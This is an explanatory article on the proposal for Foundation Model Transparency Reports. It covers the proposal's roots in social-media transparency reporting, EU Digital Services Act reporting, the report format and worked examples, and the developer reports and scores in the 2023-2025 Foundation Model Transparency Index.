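# Foundation Model Transparency Reports: the proposal, its trial and its uptake

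## Why take social media reporting as the model?

A foundation model is a large AI model trained on broad data and then adapted to many uses; the best-known examples are the models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. *Foundation Model Transparency Reports* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) proposed that the companies or groups that develop these models regularly publish reports, under fixed headings, on how they built the model, what it can and cannot do, and how people use it. The proposal first appeared in February 2024 and was published in October at AIES, a conference on AI and ethics. Its eight authors, from Stanford, MIT and Princeton, ask developers to adopt the practice voluntarily, but they also hope governments will sharpen their own disclosure rules along the same lines.

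The name comes from social media, where a transparency report is a public report that a company issues repeatedly to gather set information about its practices in one place, such as how many government requests for user data it received or how many posts it took down. Bommasani and colleagues saw a parallel between social media and AI, since each industry brought a new technology that spread fast and became an intermediary between people and their information. Social media companies began to report only after outsiders had documented harm. The researchers wanted AI developers, who disclosed little at the time, to start reporting regularly while their industry was young.

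As examples of harm, *Foundation Model Transparency Reports* cites the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained the data of millions of Facebook users, and the genocide of the Rohingya in Myanmar. How far secrecy contributed to either is less clear. The February version of the paper described such harms as "not entirely unrelated" to the platforms' opacity, while the conference version stated that they "directly relate" to it. The analogy depends on that link, because if secrecy did little to cause the harms, disclosure would have done little to prevent them.

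### The case for reports on chatbots

Two of the eight authors, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, had asked AI companies for transparency reports in June 2023, in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. Nobody outside the companies, they pointed out, knew how many people asked chatbots for medical or legal advice, or how often the answers were wrong. For each category of harmful output they wanted a company to:

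- define the category and explain how it detects such output;
- report how often people encountered it during the period;
- describe how it enforces its terms of service, where the output resulted from a breach of them, and analyse how well the enforcement works;
- describe its safeguards, such as safety filters, and analyse how well those work.

"Foundation Model Transparency Reports" considers three types of harm. People can use the models to harm others, for instance by making sexual deepfakes. They can trust false answers, such as wrong medical advice. And a system can produce objectionable material that nobody requested, as when the avatar app Lensa generated nudes from selfies that women had uploaded. Deliberate misuse resembles what social media companies already count when they enforce their rules, but wrong medical advice does not, because the user has broken no rule and the company's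 own product wrote the text.

Much of what people post on social media is public, so researchers can form some independent idea of how harmful content spreads, but they cannot see chatbot conversations. Narayanan and Kapoor considered reports from AI companies urgent for this reason. The lack of access also makes such reports harder to trust, because researchers have no public posts against which to check a chatbot company's figures.

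Narayanan and Kapoor considered the work feasible. A company can estimate frequencies from a small sample of conversations. Software can pick out the conversations about medicine, and an expert can then judge whether the chatbot answered correctly. Models that people run on their own machines can't be monitored this way, so Narayanan and Kapoor would place the duty to report on the cloud services that host such models. They expected companies to resist, citing the cost, the risk to their reputations and the value of usage data to competitors, and said policymakers should compel any that refused.

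### How the platforms came to report

Google published the first transparency report from a digital platform in 2010. It listed more than 1,200 requests from governments in 36 jurisdictions for user information or the removal of content. Brazil made 398 requests to remove about 19,000 items, and Google complied with 68 of the requests. LinkedIn, Microsoft and Twitter followed. In 2013 Edward Snowden disclosed the surveillance practices of the US National Security Agency, which gave companies a pressing reason to show customers what they handed over to governments. The campaign group Access Now, whose counts Bommasani and colleagues use, found 6 companies reporting in 2012, more than 60 in 2015, and 88 by 2021.

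A typical report now has four parts. Two cover government requests, one for information about users and the other for the removal of content under local law. The third covers copyright and trademark claims. The fourth, which the online marketplace Etsy pioneered in 2015, covers the platform's enforcement of its own rules. Companies mostly publish totals, partly to protect users' privacy.

Outside groups did much to improve the reports. The Electronic Frontier Foundation and Ranking Digital Rights scored companies on their practices, and Apple and WordPress advertised their good scores. Twitter redesigned its report after New America and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center published a toolkit of best practices.

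Voluntary reporting proved easy to stop, and new reporting of this kind by major platforms has declined steeply since 2021. X, formerly Twitter, published no transparency report in 2022 or 2023, according to Global Voices' *A decade of digital rights* (2025), and resumed only in September 2024. Ranking Digital Rights' *Score changes since 2022* lists the suspension as one cause of a drastic fall in the company's score. During the suspension, however, X did file a report in November 2023, because by then EU law required one.

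### What critics found in the voluntary reports

*How transparent are transparency reports?* (Urman and Makhortykh, 2023) compared 13 reports from ten technology companies with the Santa Clara Principles, a list of the figures that scholars and human rights advocates want platforms to publish about content moderation. The reports did fairly well on government requests, with nearly all giving numbers by country, but did badly on the companies' own decisions. Only Snapchat gave full figures for the posts and accounts it had acted against. No company gave full figures for appeals, and Apple and Amazon gave no figures for content they removed without a government's involvement. This is an awkward precedent for AI, where most of what outsiders want to know concerns the developers' own conduct.

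Urman and Makhortykh could not establish how companies chose which figures to publish. They argue that the lack of a standard invites what the legal scholar Monika Zalnieriute calls "transparency-washing", or disclosure about procedure that distracts from the matters a company should answer for. Furl, in *Transparency reports as CSR reports*, summarises a related argument by Amanda Reid, Evan Ringel and Shanetta Pendleton, who class the reports as corporate social responsibility literature and find that such reports generally lend companies legitimacy.

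Readers could rarely check the numbers. *Platform Transparency Reports*, by ADL, a US organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, found that most large platforms published only part of their data on hateful content and that outsiders had no way to verify it. Even figures reported honestly may not be comparable, because companies that count users or violations by different methods will produce different totals from the same behaviour.

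There is little evidence that reporting changed what companies did. Twitter's redesign and the advertised scores show companies responding to pressure, but they are changes in what companies said about themselves. Christopher Parsons, who studied Canadian telecommunications firms, saw a risk that the reports would end up "coaching governments on how to compel information from firms" (quoted in Urman and Makhortykh). Compiling the figures also takes money and staff that a company might otherwise use for moderation.

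Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford raised a deeper objection in 2018, arguing that seeing into a system at one moment isn't the same as understanding it, and that disclosure leaves it to individuals to act on what they learn, even if they have no power to do so.

Bommasani and colleagues accept that the critiques are "often valid", but reply that transparency is only a means to other goals. They think the way the requirements are put into practice determines whether it is "performative and unverifiable or substantive and rigorous". Three of the six design principles behind their own format keep strengths of the platforms' reports, and the other three respond to faults, including the lack of a common standard. A common standard is a reasonable answer to Urman and Makhortykh, since companies that must follow one cannot choose their own figures. It is a weaker answer to Ananny and Crawford, whose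 objection would apply even to a complete and accurate report.

### What compulsion achieved in the EU

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU law that requires online platforms to publish transparency reports, is the best available test of that reply. According to the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*, all online intermediaries must report at least once a year on their content moderation, including the error rates of their automated systems. Services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of its population, must report twice a year and describe their moderators' language skills. They must also assess the risks they pose, undergo independent audits every year and give researchers access to data.

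The first round, in late 2023, included the kind of detail that voluntary reports had rarely contained. X, for example, had more than 2,000 moderators whose primary language was English, but at most two for each of Bulgarian, Croatian, Dutch, Hebrew, Italian, Latvian and Polish.

But the law did not at first prescribe a format, and each company devised its own. *Counting without accountability?* (2025), by Jella Ohnesorge of HIIG, a Berlin internet research institute, analyses the 2024 reports of seven platforms. Facebook listed official orders by country in one table and by type of content in another, so a reader could not find out, for example, how many orders about terrorist content came from Italy. It put about 45% of its user notices under "other illegal content". Snapchat received 82,011 notices about possible false information and deleted 106 items, but did not explain why it deleted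 those and not the rest.

Since July 2025 the European Commission has required a common, machine-readable template for DSA transparency reports, and companies published the first reports using it in February 2026. Its categories match those of the DSA Transparency Database, a public register to which platforms submit an entry for each moderation decision. The Commission expected the template to let outsiders compare platforms and check the reports against the register (*Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity*, 2026).

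Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, did so for eight large social media platforms, using 630 million register entries from the second half of 2025. All eight had failed to follow the instructions in some way. The researchers also compared the two sources' counts of how often each platform had acted on its own initiative against breaches of its terms, which should match.

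| Platform | Actions in the register (millions) | Actions in the company's report (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.87 | 171.81 |
| Instagram | 53.09 | 55.92 |
| Pinterest | 168.57 | 184.34 |
| TikTok | 169.18 | 258.69 |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 | 4.01 |
| Snapchat | 0.69 | 19.79 |
| YouTube (excluding ads) | 0.17 | 29.95 |
| X | none | 20.87 |

Some figures were implausible on their own. YouTube's numbers implied 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, which has 18 million residents. YouTube also reported a recall of 0.0015 for its automated moderation of user content, which would mean the system caught only 0.15% of violating material.

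X is the clearest example of how a report alone can mislead readers about a company's disclosure. Trujillo and colleagues scored its report 4.67 out of 5, tied for the highest score, but its register entries 1 out of 5, the lowest possible. They suspect that separate teams handle the two.

The template therefore helped expose the contradictions, because researchers could use a computer to compare each company's account with a second source, but it did not make the numbers accurate. Trujillo and colleagues want clearer definitions, automatic validation of files before publication and real enforcement. Companies filed a second round of harmonised reports in August 2026. The European Commission's *Workshop on transparency obligations for content moderation under the Digital Services Act* records that on 2 December 2026 officials and platforms were still discussing data quality and inconsistencies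 between the reports and the register.

### ChatGPT under the same law

OpenAI already files reports of this kind. Its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* accompanies data, reported on the EU template, for ChatGPT, its search function, the video generator Sora and two smaller services. OpenAI also publishes the kind of figures that Google started with. According to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*, in the first half of 2026 it received 146 government requests for user content, 620 for other user data and 28 emergency requests. It made 126,597 reports to the US clearinghouse for child exploitation.

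These filings cover only part of what Narayanan and Kapoor wanted. The EU template has headings for official orders, notices from users, the company's own moderation, complaints and automated tools. A wrong answer to a medical question fits none of these unless someone complains about it or the company acts on it. Counting the violations a company dealt with also doesn't show how many it missed, which is why Narayanan and Kapoor's essay
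 included a request for estimates from samples.

The European Commission announced on 31 August 2026 that ChatGPT counts as a very large online search engine, which means OpenAI will face heavier obligations by January 2027 (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) explains that these include independent audits and access to data for outside researchers, the two checks that voluntary reports most lacked. The designation is based on ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU, but most people use the ordinary chat interface, which does not necessarily search the web. Vermeulen and Lemoine think OpenAI may have to assess the risks of the chat function as a "related system", but the Commission has not yet decided.

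## What would a report contain?

In the format that Bommasani and colleagues designed, each report would cover one model or one family of related models, from the collection of training data to the effects on users. The EU's template deals with content moderation, so a company can complete it without disclosing anything about how it built its model.

### Six principles and a fixed list

The best social media reports already follow three of the six principles behind the format. Companies publish them in one place (centralisation) and organise them under headings so that readers know what to expect (structure), and the better reports explain terms that outsiders might misread, such as "user" (contextualisation). Bommasani and colleagues call the other three principles independent specification (outsiders choose the contents), standardisation (every company reports the same items in the same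 form) and methodologies (each company explains how it calculated its figures).

To meet the first two of these, every developer would report on the same 100 items, taken from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a 2023 scorecard of what developers disclose. "Independent" here means independent of the companies, since seven of the eight people who wrote the proposal had also written the Index. Each report would be a single document, which makes it centralised, and would use the Index's groups and subgroups as its structure. The proposal gives three worked examples of context and methods but no comparable rule for them, so developers would have to decide for themselves how much to explain about most items.

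The Index calls its items indicators and treats each as a yes-or-no question about whether a developer discloses something. In a report, the developer would supply the information itself. The indicators fall into three groups:

- **Upstream (32 indicators)** covers what goes into building the model, including the sources of the training data, any copyrighted material in it, the wages of the people who label it and the energy used in training.
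- **Model (33)** covers the model itself, including its size, its capabilities, tests of the harm people could do with it on purpose, and whether outsiders can reproduce those tests.
- **Downstream (35)** covers distribution and use, including prohibited uses, how the company enforces the prohibitions, inquiries from governments and the number of users in each country.

Bommasani and colleagues expect different people to use different parts of a report. Details of the training data would help the parties to copyright lawsuits and researchers who study bias. Figures on wages would help data workers organise, and figures on computing would show whether governments could realistically license the largest training runs. Some benefits would come only if many developers reported, because one company's usage figures reveal little about the wider economy.

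A developer may want to withhold an item because the information is expensive to produce, could expose the company to lawsuits or could help its competitors. The researchers ask the developer to keep the item in the report anyway, mark the information as unavailable and, if possible, explain why. Their example is OpenAI, which said it was withholding GPT-4's size and training data because of competition and safety.

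*Foundation Model Transparency Reports* also recommends publishing the report wherever people obtain the model. Meta's Llama 2, for instance, is available from GitHub, Microsoft Azure and Hugging Face as well as from Meta, so someone can download it without visiting Meta's website. Governments might also collect all developers' reports in a single database, as the EU does for platforms.

### Example one: a carbon footprint

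*Estimating the Carbon Footprint of BLOOM, a 176B Parameter Language Model* (Luccioni, Viguier and Ligozat, 2023) is the researchers' example of good upstream reporting. More than a thousand volunteers and academics built BLOOM in a year-long workshop and trained it on a French public supercomputer. The study starts with the processors that did the training, known as GPUs, which ran for a combined 1,082,990 hours. At 400 watts each, they used about 433,000 kilowatt-hours. French electricity produced about 57 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, according to a source the study names, so training emitted 24.7 tonnes.

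Most estimates stop there, but Luccioni and colleagues also measured what the computer cluster consumed when it was switched on but idle. They found that only about 54% of its power went on running the training code. The rest added 14.6 tonnes, and manufacturing the equipment added 11.2, bringing the total to 50.5. A developer could therefore honestly report either 25 tonnes or 50, and readers could not compare the figure with another company's unless they knew what it included. Even the larger total omits the trial runs that preceded the final one. According to *BLOOM* (2022), the model's technical paper, the final training accounted for only about 37% of the emissions from all the project's computing.

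Location affects a model's reported footprint as much as scope does. *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (2025) put BLOOM's footprint at 220 tonnes, compared with published figures of 50 to 80, because its estimate rests on different assumptions about location and electricity mix. Accounting rules can make an even bigger difference. For two of its Llama 4 models, Meta published one figure of 1,999 tonnes, based on the electricity grids where it trained them, and another of zero, after counting its renewable energy purchases (*The Llama 4 Herd* (2026)).

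### Example two: a test score

The second example, a warning, concerns MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects that developers long used to compare language models. When Google introduced its Gemini models in December 2023, it compared a score of 90.0% for the largest, Gemini Ultra, with 86.4% for OpenAI's GPT-4. Bommasani and colleagues objected that the comparison obscured a difference in method. They said Google had given Gemini 32 examples in the prompt and had it reason step by step, whereas GPT-4 had received five examples and answered directly.

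They were right that the methods differed, but they misdescribed Google's. According to *Gemini* (2023), Google's technical report, the 32 referred to answers, not examples. Gemini worked through each question 32 times. If enough of the answers agreed, Google used the most common one, and if not, it used the answer the model considered most likely without any written reasoning. The same report's appendix compares the two models on equal terms:

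| Method | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| One direct answer | 84.0% | 84.2% |
| 32 reasoned answers, with the fallback | 90.0% | 87.3% |
| Google's headline comparison (32 answers for Gemini, 5 examples for GPT-4) | 90.0% | 86.4% |

Gemini's lead thus depended on the prompting method and disappeared when each model gave one direct answer. Google disclosed in a footnote under the headline figures that the earlier models' scores came from different prompting techniques, but readers had to go to the appendix of a long technical report to learn how much the techniques mattered.

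Under the proposal, a developer would report each score with the method used to get it, including the exact prompts and software. The software matters because, as the proposal notes, Clémentine Fourrier and colleagues found that different implementations of MMLU produced different scores and sometimes changed which model ranked first.

### Example three: broken rules

Several downstream indicators concern how often people break a developer's usage policy. For these, Bommasani and colleagues adopt Narayanan and Kapoor's idea of estimating total violations from a sample, as social media companies do for hate speech.

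As a made-up example, suppose a company draws 10,000 conversations at random from 10 million, and reviewers find 30 violations. The estimated rate, p, is 30 divided by 10,000, or 0.3%. For a sample of size n, the 95% margin of error is roughly 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), which comes to 0.11 percentage points. The true rate therefore probably lies between about 0.2% and 0.4%. Across all 10 million conversations, that means about 30,000 violations, give or take 11,000.

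Now suppose that the company's automatic filter caught 12,000 violations in the same period. If the company published only that figure, it would leave out about 18,000 others. The count would also be a poor guide to trends, because it would fall to zero if the company stopped looking for violations. If the company improved its filter and caught 20,000, the published number would rise by two-thirds even though users had behaved as before.

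A sample can miss rare violations. If only one conversation in a million involved a particular serious offence, a sample of 10,000 would almost always contain no cases. Finding none would show only that the rate was probably below 0.03%, so there could still be nearly 3,000 cases in 10 million conversations. Reviewers can also make mistakes, and wrongly flagging one innocent conversation in every thousand would add about ten false violations to the 30 real ones. Bommasani and colleagues allow for other kinds of sampling. A company could, for instance, review a larger share of the conversations that software flags as suspicious, as long as it corrected for this when calculating the total.

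### The sample report

Bommasani and colleagues assembled a sample report from information that developers had already published. No single company disclosed enough, so the researchers combined entries from nine of the ten developers scored by the Index, all except Amazon. By their count, at least one developer disclosed something on 82 of the 100 indicators. The other 18 included several about data workers and several about how many people use a model and how it affects them. The sample omits those 18, although the researchers' own rule would have a developer list them and mark them as unavailable.

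The entry for Llama 2's development duration shows why a number needs a unit and a method. It reads "3.3M hours", which would be about 377 years of calendar time. *Llama 2*, Meta's paper on the models (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023), reported 3,311,616 GPU hours, added up over four models of different sizes. The entry therefore measures computing time, and the sample does not include how long the work took. Luccioni and colleagues gave both figures for BLOOM, 1.08 million GPU hours and 118 days.

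The energy entry, "1 * 10^9 mWh", should have been in watt-hours. Touvron and colleagues listed the processors' power as 400 watts for three of the models and 350 for the fourth. Multiplying each model's hours by its watts gives a total of 1.27 billion watt-hours, or 1,273 megawatt-hours. With a small m, the unit is the milliwatt-hour, and a billion of those make one megawatt-hour, about what an American home uses in a month. The printed entry is therefore too low by a factor of almost 1,300. A reader who took "mWh" to mean megawatt-hours would get a figure nearly 800,000 times too high.

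The carbon entry, 539 tonnes, does match Meta's paper, but it is unclear whether the figure includes the data centre's overheads, such as cooling. In *LLaMA* (2023), its paper on the previous models, Meta multiplied the processors' energy by a factor for these overheads, and then by the US average of 0.385 kilograms of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour. For Llama 2, multiplying the processors' energy by the US average alone gives 490 tonnes. Adding 10% for overheads gives exactly 539, so Meta probably used the same method. Yet the Llama 2 paper says that the calculation left out cooling, while the caption to its table describes the wattage as adjusted for "power usage efficiency", a measure of such overheads.

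Other entries are questionable or thin. The one on filtering harmful data describes filtering a collection of images for BLOOMZ, which is a text model based on BLOOM. That entry probably belongs to Stability AI's image generator, Stable Diffusion 2. Anthropic had disclosed that some of its data workers "were paid significantly above the minimum wage in California", but the entry on wages contains no amount. The entry on independent evaluation of BLOOMZ's limitations notes only that anyone can download the model and could therefore evaluate it. Many entries refer the reader to another document, which defeats the purpose of putting everything in one place.

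Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They present the sample as some of the best practice then available, not as the best possible, and say Meta's figure for duration needs more explanation. They also found that developers divide the work of building a model so differently that their answers about data and labour may not be comparable. The Index's researchers had learned some details of how companies enforce their rules only by breaking those rules on purpose.

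### How it differs from other reports

AI developers already publish model cards, which describe a model's properties, tests and intended uses, usually when they release it. Datasheets do the same for datasets. Both consist largely of open-ended questions, such as why someone created a dataset, and developers vary widely in how many they answer. Llama 2's model card has most of the headings that the inventors of model cards recommended but skips several of the detailed questions. Bommasani and colleagues want narrower questions that are easier to compare across companies. Their list also covers labour and the effects of use, because the reports are meant for the public and regulators, whereas model cards mainly serve AI researchers.

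Financial reporting in the United States is much stricter. Listed companies must report every quarter and every year, and disclose sudden events such as a bankruptcy. They follow common accounting standards, and a separate board sets standards for the auditors who check their accounts. Congress and regulators built this system largely in response to the crash of 1929 and, later, the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Bommasani and colleagues treat it as a precedent for government intervention when an industry discloses too little. In *Constructing Transparency Reporting for AI Foundation Models*, the policy analyst Tim Bernard (2024) found it a less helpful guide, because lawmakers wrote those rules after scandals had shown them what companies needed to disclose, and nobody yet has comparable knowledge about AI.

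Doctors, pharmacists and patients can report a drug's suspected side effects to the US Food and Drug Administration, and a manufacturer that receives such a report must pass it on. By September 2023 the agency's database held more than 27 million reports, which can lead it to review a drug's safety. A periodic report from the manufacturer would be slower to reveal an unexpected danger, and it would depend on what the manufacturer had noticed. Bommasani and colleagues think AI will need a similar system for reporting adverse events, alongside transparency reports, as specific harms come to light.

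### What the design leaves open

The proposal calls for periodic reports from developers but sets no interval. This matters little for training data or the energy used in training, which are fixed once training ends, but usage figures quickly go out of date. A company that chooses its own timing could also delay a report until its figures look better.

The researchers did not estimate what a report would cost. They ask developers to disclose their costs so that policymakers can weigh them against the benefits, but developers that would rather not report have a reason to quote high figures. The researchers expect some savings, because a company could use one report to meet overlapping requirements in several countries.

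The rule on missing items is a larger concession. The fixed list prevents companies from choosing the questions, but they can still choose which ones to answer, and a report with many gaps would comply if it justified each one. The researchers argue that readers would at least see what was missing. Readers often can't see this in social media reports whose contents the company chose.

Bernard pointed out that outsiders will be unable to verify the reports unless the law requires independent access or audits, and the proposal requires neither. Some of the model indicators offer a partial check, since they cover whether third parties have tested the model and whether outsiders could repeat the developer's tests. But nobody outside the company can check what it paid its data workers or how many violations its reviewers found. Bommasani and colleagues reply to such doubts only in general terms.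 They concede that disclosure may not lead to real change, but regard it as a natural first step in a secretive industry, with other reforms to follow.

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model's trained parameters, so its developer cannot see most of the use. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor proposed that hosting services report usage instead. This relied on most people using hosted versions, since running a model at home takes expensive hardware and some expertise. The later proposal applies the same 100 indicators, including those on usage, to every developer. Hosting services would display the developer's report but would not have to contribute figures of their own.

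## What happened when developers were asked to file reports?

The Index scored developers on 100 indicators, and the proposal turns these into a form for developers to fill in. In early 2024 the researchers asked developers to complete the form, then scored their responses.

For the first edition of *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, in October 2023, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2023) searched public documents for information about ten developers' main models, without the developers' help. All ten companies saw their scores before publication, and eight contested some of them. The average score was 37 out of 100. Meta came first with 54 and Amazon last with 12. Amazon and two startups, AI21 Labs and Inflection, scored zero on the 32 upstream indicators.

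### The 2024 trial

For the second edition, *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024) wrote to the leaders of 19 developers and asked each for a report on its flagship model. Fourteen developers filed one, while 01.AI, Databricks, xAI, Cohere and Inflection did not. Cohere and Inflection had been in the first edition but declined to take part in the second.

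Developers submitted their reports in February 2024. Two researchers independently scored every answer by the same standards as before. They agreed on 85.3% of the 1,400 decisions and settled the other 206 by discussion. Developers then had several weeks to contest their scores by email and video call, and many added information. Each developer approved the final version of its report, and the researchers published all 14 in May.

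Bommasani and colleagues called the results "rudimentary forms" of the transparency reports they had in mind. The reports gathered each developer's information in one place, under headings that outsiders had chosen. But the researchers requested and published all the reports, so the trial did not test whether developers would report regularly on their own. Each developer also chose its own flagship model. The researchers acknowledged that a company could raise its score by choosing its most transparent model, and that they had no way to check.

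The average score was 58, and scores ranged from 33 for the startup Adept to 85 for StarCoder, a programming model that Hugging Face and ServiceNow built through an open collaboration called BigCode. StarCoder earned all 32 upstream points. Of the 100 indicators, 96 were met by at least one developer, up from 82 in the first edition, so almost every item on the list was something at least one developer could disclose.

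### Where the extra 21 points came from

About 14 of the 21 points came from information that developers made public for the exercise. The average developer disclosed something new on 16.6 indicators, though not always enough to earn a point. AI21 Labs published its first model card for Jurassic-2, and six developers gave new details of the computing they had used. These disclosures are the best evidence for the proposal, because the developers already had much of this information and released it when asked in a structured way.

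The other seven points have several causes. The eight developers that appeared in both editions gained 19 points on average, so changes in the list of companies account for about two points of the overall rise. Five of those eight reported on a different model from the one the researchers scored in 2023. Developers also know their own documents better than outsiders do, so some points probably reflect already public information that the first search missed.

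Three developers reported on the same model both times, which makes for a cleaner comparison:

| Developer | Model | October 2023 | May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | Jurassic-2 | 25 | 75 |
| Meta | Llama 2 | 54 | 60 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4 | 48 | 49 |

AI21 Labs tripled its score without changing its model. OpenAI gained only one point, for explaining that it had withdrawn its tool for detecting AI-written text because the tool was inaccurate. The request for a report evidently had a large effect on AI21 Labs, which had disclosed little and was willing to disclose more, but almost none on OpenAI, the developer of the best-known model.

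Some of the gains also mean less than they seem to. The average score on data labour rose from 17% to 50%, largely because three developers reported that they used no outside workers. The other 11 averaged 36%, and only Stability AI disclosed both that it used such workers and what it paid them.

The scorers judged whether an answer was sufficient, not whether it was true. Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses, reported training its model on 1,024 processors for 74 days, for a total of 910,000 processor-hours. Running that many processors for 74 days would take about 1.8 million. Writer's energy figure of 812 megawatt-hours fits the larger total better, since it works out at about 450 watts per processor rather than 890. The mismatch may be a slip, but an auditor would have asked about it, and Bommasani and colleagues reproduce the figures without comment.

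### What stayed blank

No developer scored on the indicators for usage reports, geographic statistics, affected market sectors or affected individuals. These cover who uses a model, where, for what and with what effect, which is close to what the comparison with social media was meant to highlight.

Some developers could not have answered questions about how people use their models, because developers that release open-weight models or sell their models to other businesses often don't see that use. OpenAI and Anthropic have a weaker excuse, because they run chatbots with large numbers of individual users.

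The average score fell in only one subgroup of indicators, access to training data, where it went from 20% to 7%. Bommasani and colleagues attribute this to legal risk, since a company that opens its data may reveal copyrighted, private or illegal material. The German developer Aleph Alpha replied that its country's copyright law required it to delete training data after use. Only StarCoder's developers scored on the copyright status of their data, its licences, the people who created it and the personal information in it.

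Developers also answered the easier questions on a topic more often than the harder ones. Twelve of the 14 described their model's risks and eight demonstrated them, but only five had published tests of unintentional harm and four of deliberate misuse.

When the researchers asked why information was missing, some companies cited lawsuits or trade secrets. Others did not have the information or depended on someone else for it, such as the cloud provider that knew how much energy training had used. In large companies, the approval process was also an obstacle, because lawyers, engineers, product managers and executives all had to agree before the company released anything. Some developers said they had taken part because their customers wanted to know how transparent the products were.

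### Fewer reports in 2025

Companies were less willing to file reports for the third edition, published in December 2025. Wan, Klyman and colleagues approached 23 companies, and seven agreed (*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025). The share agreeing fell from 74% to 30%, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Apple, Microsoft, Nvidia and Cohere were among those that declined. One company said its team was too busy, and another said it did not see itself as an AI developer.

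The researchers also compiled reports from public sources for six important companies that had not filed. All 13 companies could respond to their initial scores. The average score was just under 41.

| Company | Who prepared the report in 2025 | 2024 score | 2025 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Company | 64 | 95 |
| Writer | Company | 56 | 72 |
| AI21 Labs | Company | 75 | 66 |
| Anthropic | Researchers | 51 | 46 |
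| Google | Company | 47 | 41 |
| Amazon | Company | 41 | 39 |
| OpenAI | Company | 49 | 35 |
| DeepSeek | Researchers | – | 32 |
| Meta | Company | 60 | 31 |
| Alibaba | Researchers | – | 26 |
| Mistral | Researchers | 55 | 18 |
| Midjourney | Researchers | – | 14 |
| xAI | Researchers | – | 14 |

The average score fell by 17 points, mostly because the companies in the Index changed. The five developers that left after 2024 had averaged about 63, while the four that joined averaged 21.5. The average for the nine companies in both editions fell six points, from about 55 to 49.

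The researchers had also rewritten the list of indicators, keeping nine unchanged, adapting 36 and adding 55. Some requirements became stricter. In 2024 a developer could earn a point for describing its model's capabilities in terms as vague as "text generation", but now it had to list the capabilities it had specifically trained for. Others became easier to meet. A developer could now score by naming its five largest sources of a type of data instead of all of them, or by explaining that its cloud provider held the energy figures.

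Wan and colleagues did not estimate the net effect of these changes. The new list could account for the whole six-point fall, and could have lowered scores by more than six points if the companies had otherwise become more open. But it can't account for the differences between companies, since IBM gained 31 points and Meta lost 29 on the same list.

Some companies disclosed less than before. In 2024 AI21 Labs gave the size of its training data, 1.2 trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models process), and OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider. Neither company disclosed the same information in 2025. Meta had reported using 16,000 processors for Llama 2, but for Llama 4 it gave only the type of processor and the total hours, not the number. Mistral's fall was partly due to a change of model. Its 2024 report covered Mistral 7B, which anyone could download, whereas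 the 2025 assessment covered Medium 3, which Mistral did not release for download.

### Did filing a report make the difference?

The seven companies that filed reports in 2025 averaged 54, and the six that did not averaged 25. Wan and colleagues offer two explanations. A company can include unpublished information in its report that outside researchers could not find, and companies that refuse to file may be more secretive anyway.

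Companies that filed reports seem to have been more open to begin with, and filing also seems to have led them to disclose more. The researchers looked at six indicators that a company can satisfy only by publishing something, such as its code or its terms of use, so that outsiders could find the evidence. Companies that filed averaged 4.6 points out of six and the others 3.5, a smaller gap than on the full list of indicators. The gap was widest upstream, where 59% of the indicators were ones on which only companies that had filed scored.

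Human searchers also miss information. For the six companies that had not filed reports, the researchers ran an AI agent alongside their own search. On average, the agent found additional information on 13 indicators per company and missed information the researchers had found on eight. People still had to check its results because some were irrelevant. The 2023 edition relied on human searchers alone, so its average of 37 was probably somewhat too low, and the improvement in 2024 correspondingly smaller than it looked.

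IBM's report came close to what the proposal described. IBM earned every upstream point and disclosed that the model cost about $10 million, including $4 million for processing data. Almost all its answers followed the format of the examples the researchers supplied with the form. The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses. Wan and colleagues suggest that such customers ask for more information because they take on some of the model's risks when they build products with it.

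The proposal asks developers to explain missing items, and the responses also differed in how specific their explanations were. For 27 indicators, Anthropic said only that the information was proprietary. Google declined to disclose 30 items but gave more specific reasons for some of them, which readers can more easily challenge. For example, it said that details of its computing, combined with other facts about the model, could help competitors or attackers reconstruct its methods.

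### Objections to the scoring

The fullest critique of the Index, *How the Foundation Model Transparency Index Distorts Transparency*, appeared in October 2023, soon after the first edition. Lambert (2023) wrote it with SE Gyges, Stella Biderman and Aviya Skowron. EleutherAI, a research group that builds open models, has published a revised version. The four had worked on BLOOMZ or belonged to institutions that had, and they thought the Index had treated it unfairly. The Index's researchers had given BLOOMZ 53 points, while the critics counted 87, later revised to 85.

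Part of the dispute was about facts. The researchers had marked BLOOMZ as not disclosing who owned the computers that trained it, although the model's paper, which its documentation linked to, contained the answer. Asking developers to file reports largely solves this problem, since they can point to the evidence themselves. It also creates a smaller problem, because the researchers stopped looking for information that a company did not realise was relevant once companies filed their own reports. In 2023 they had sometimes awarded points for it.

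The critics' objection to the weighting is harder to fix. Every indicator counts for one point, so a topic's weight depends on how many indicators the researchers wrote for it. Describing a model's limitations, demonstrating them and having a third party evaluate them earned one point each. Releasing the model's weights (its trained parameters) and its training data, which the critics considered most fundamental, earned three points in total. The critics estimated that a developer could score as low as 30 if it concentrated on releasing its data, model and evaluation methods. GPT-4 scored 48, even though OpenAI had disclosed almost nothing about how it built the model.

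The Index's researchers replied that a developer who releases a model's weights earns points on six indicators, including those for a change log and a policy on retiring old versions. The critics pointed out that GPT-4 had earned five of the six points without releasing any weights. In the 2023 paper, Bommasani and colleagues explain that they split complex topics into several questions so that each could be answered yes or no. This explains the number of questions but doesn't justify counting them all equally.

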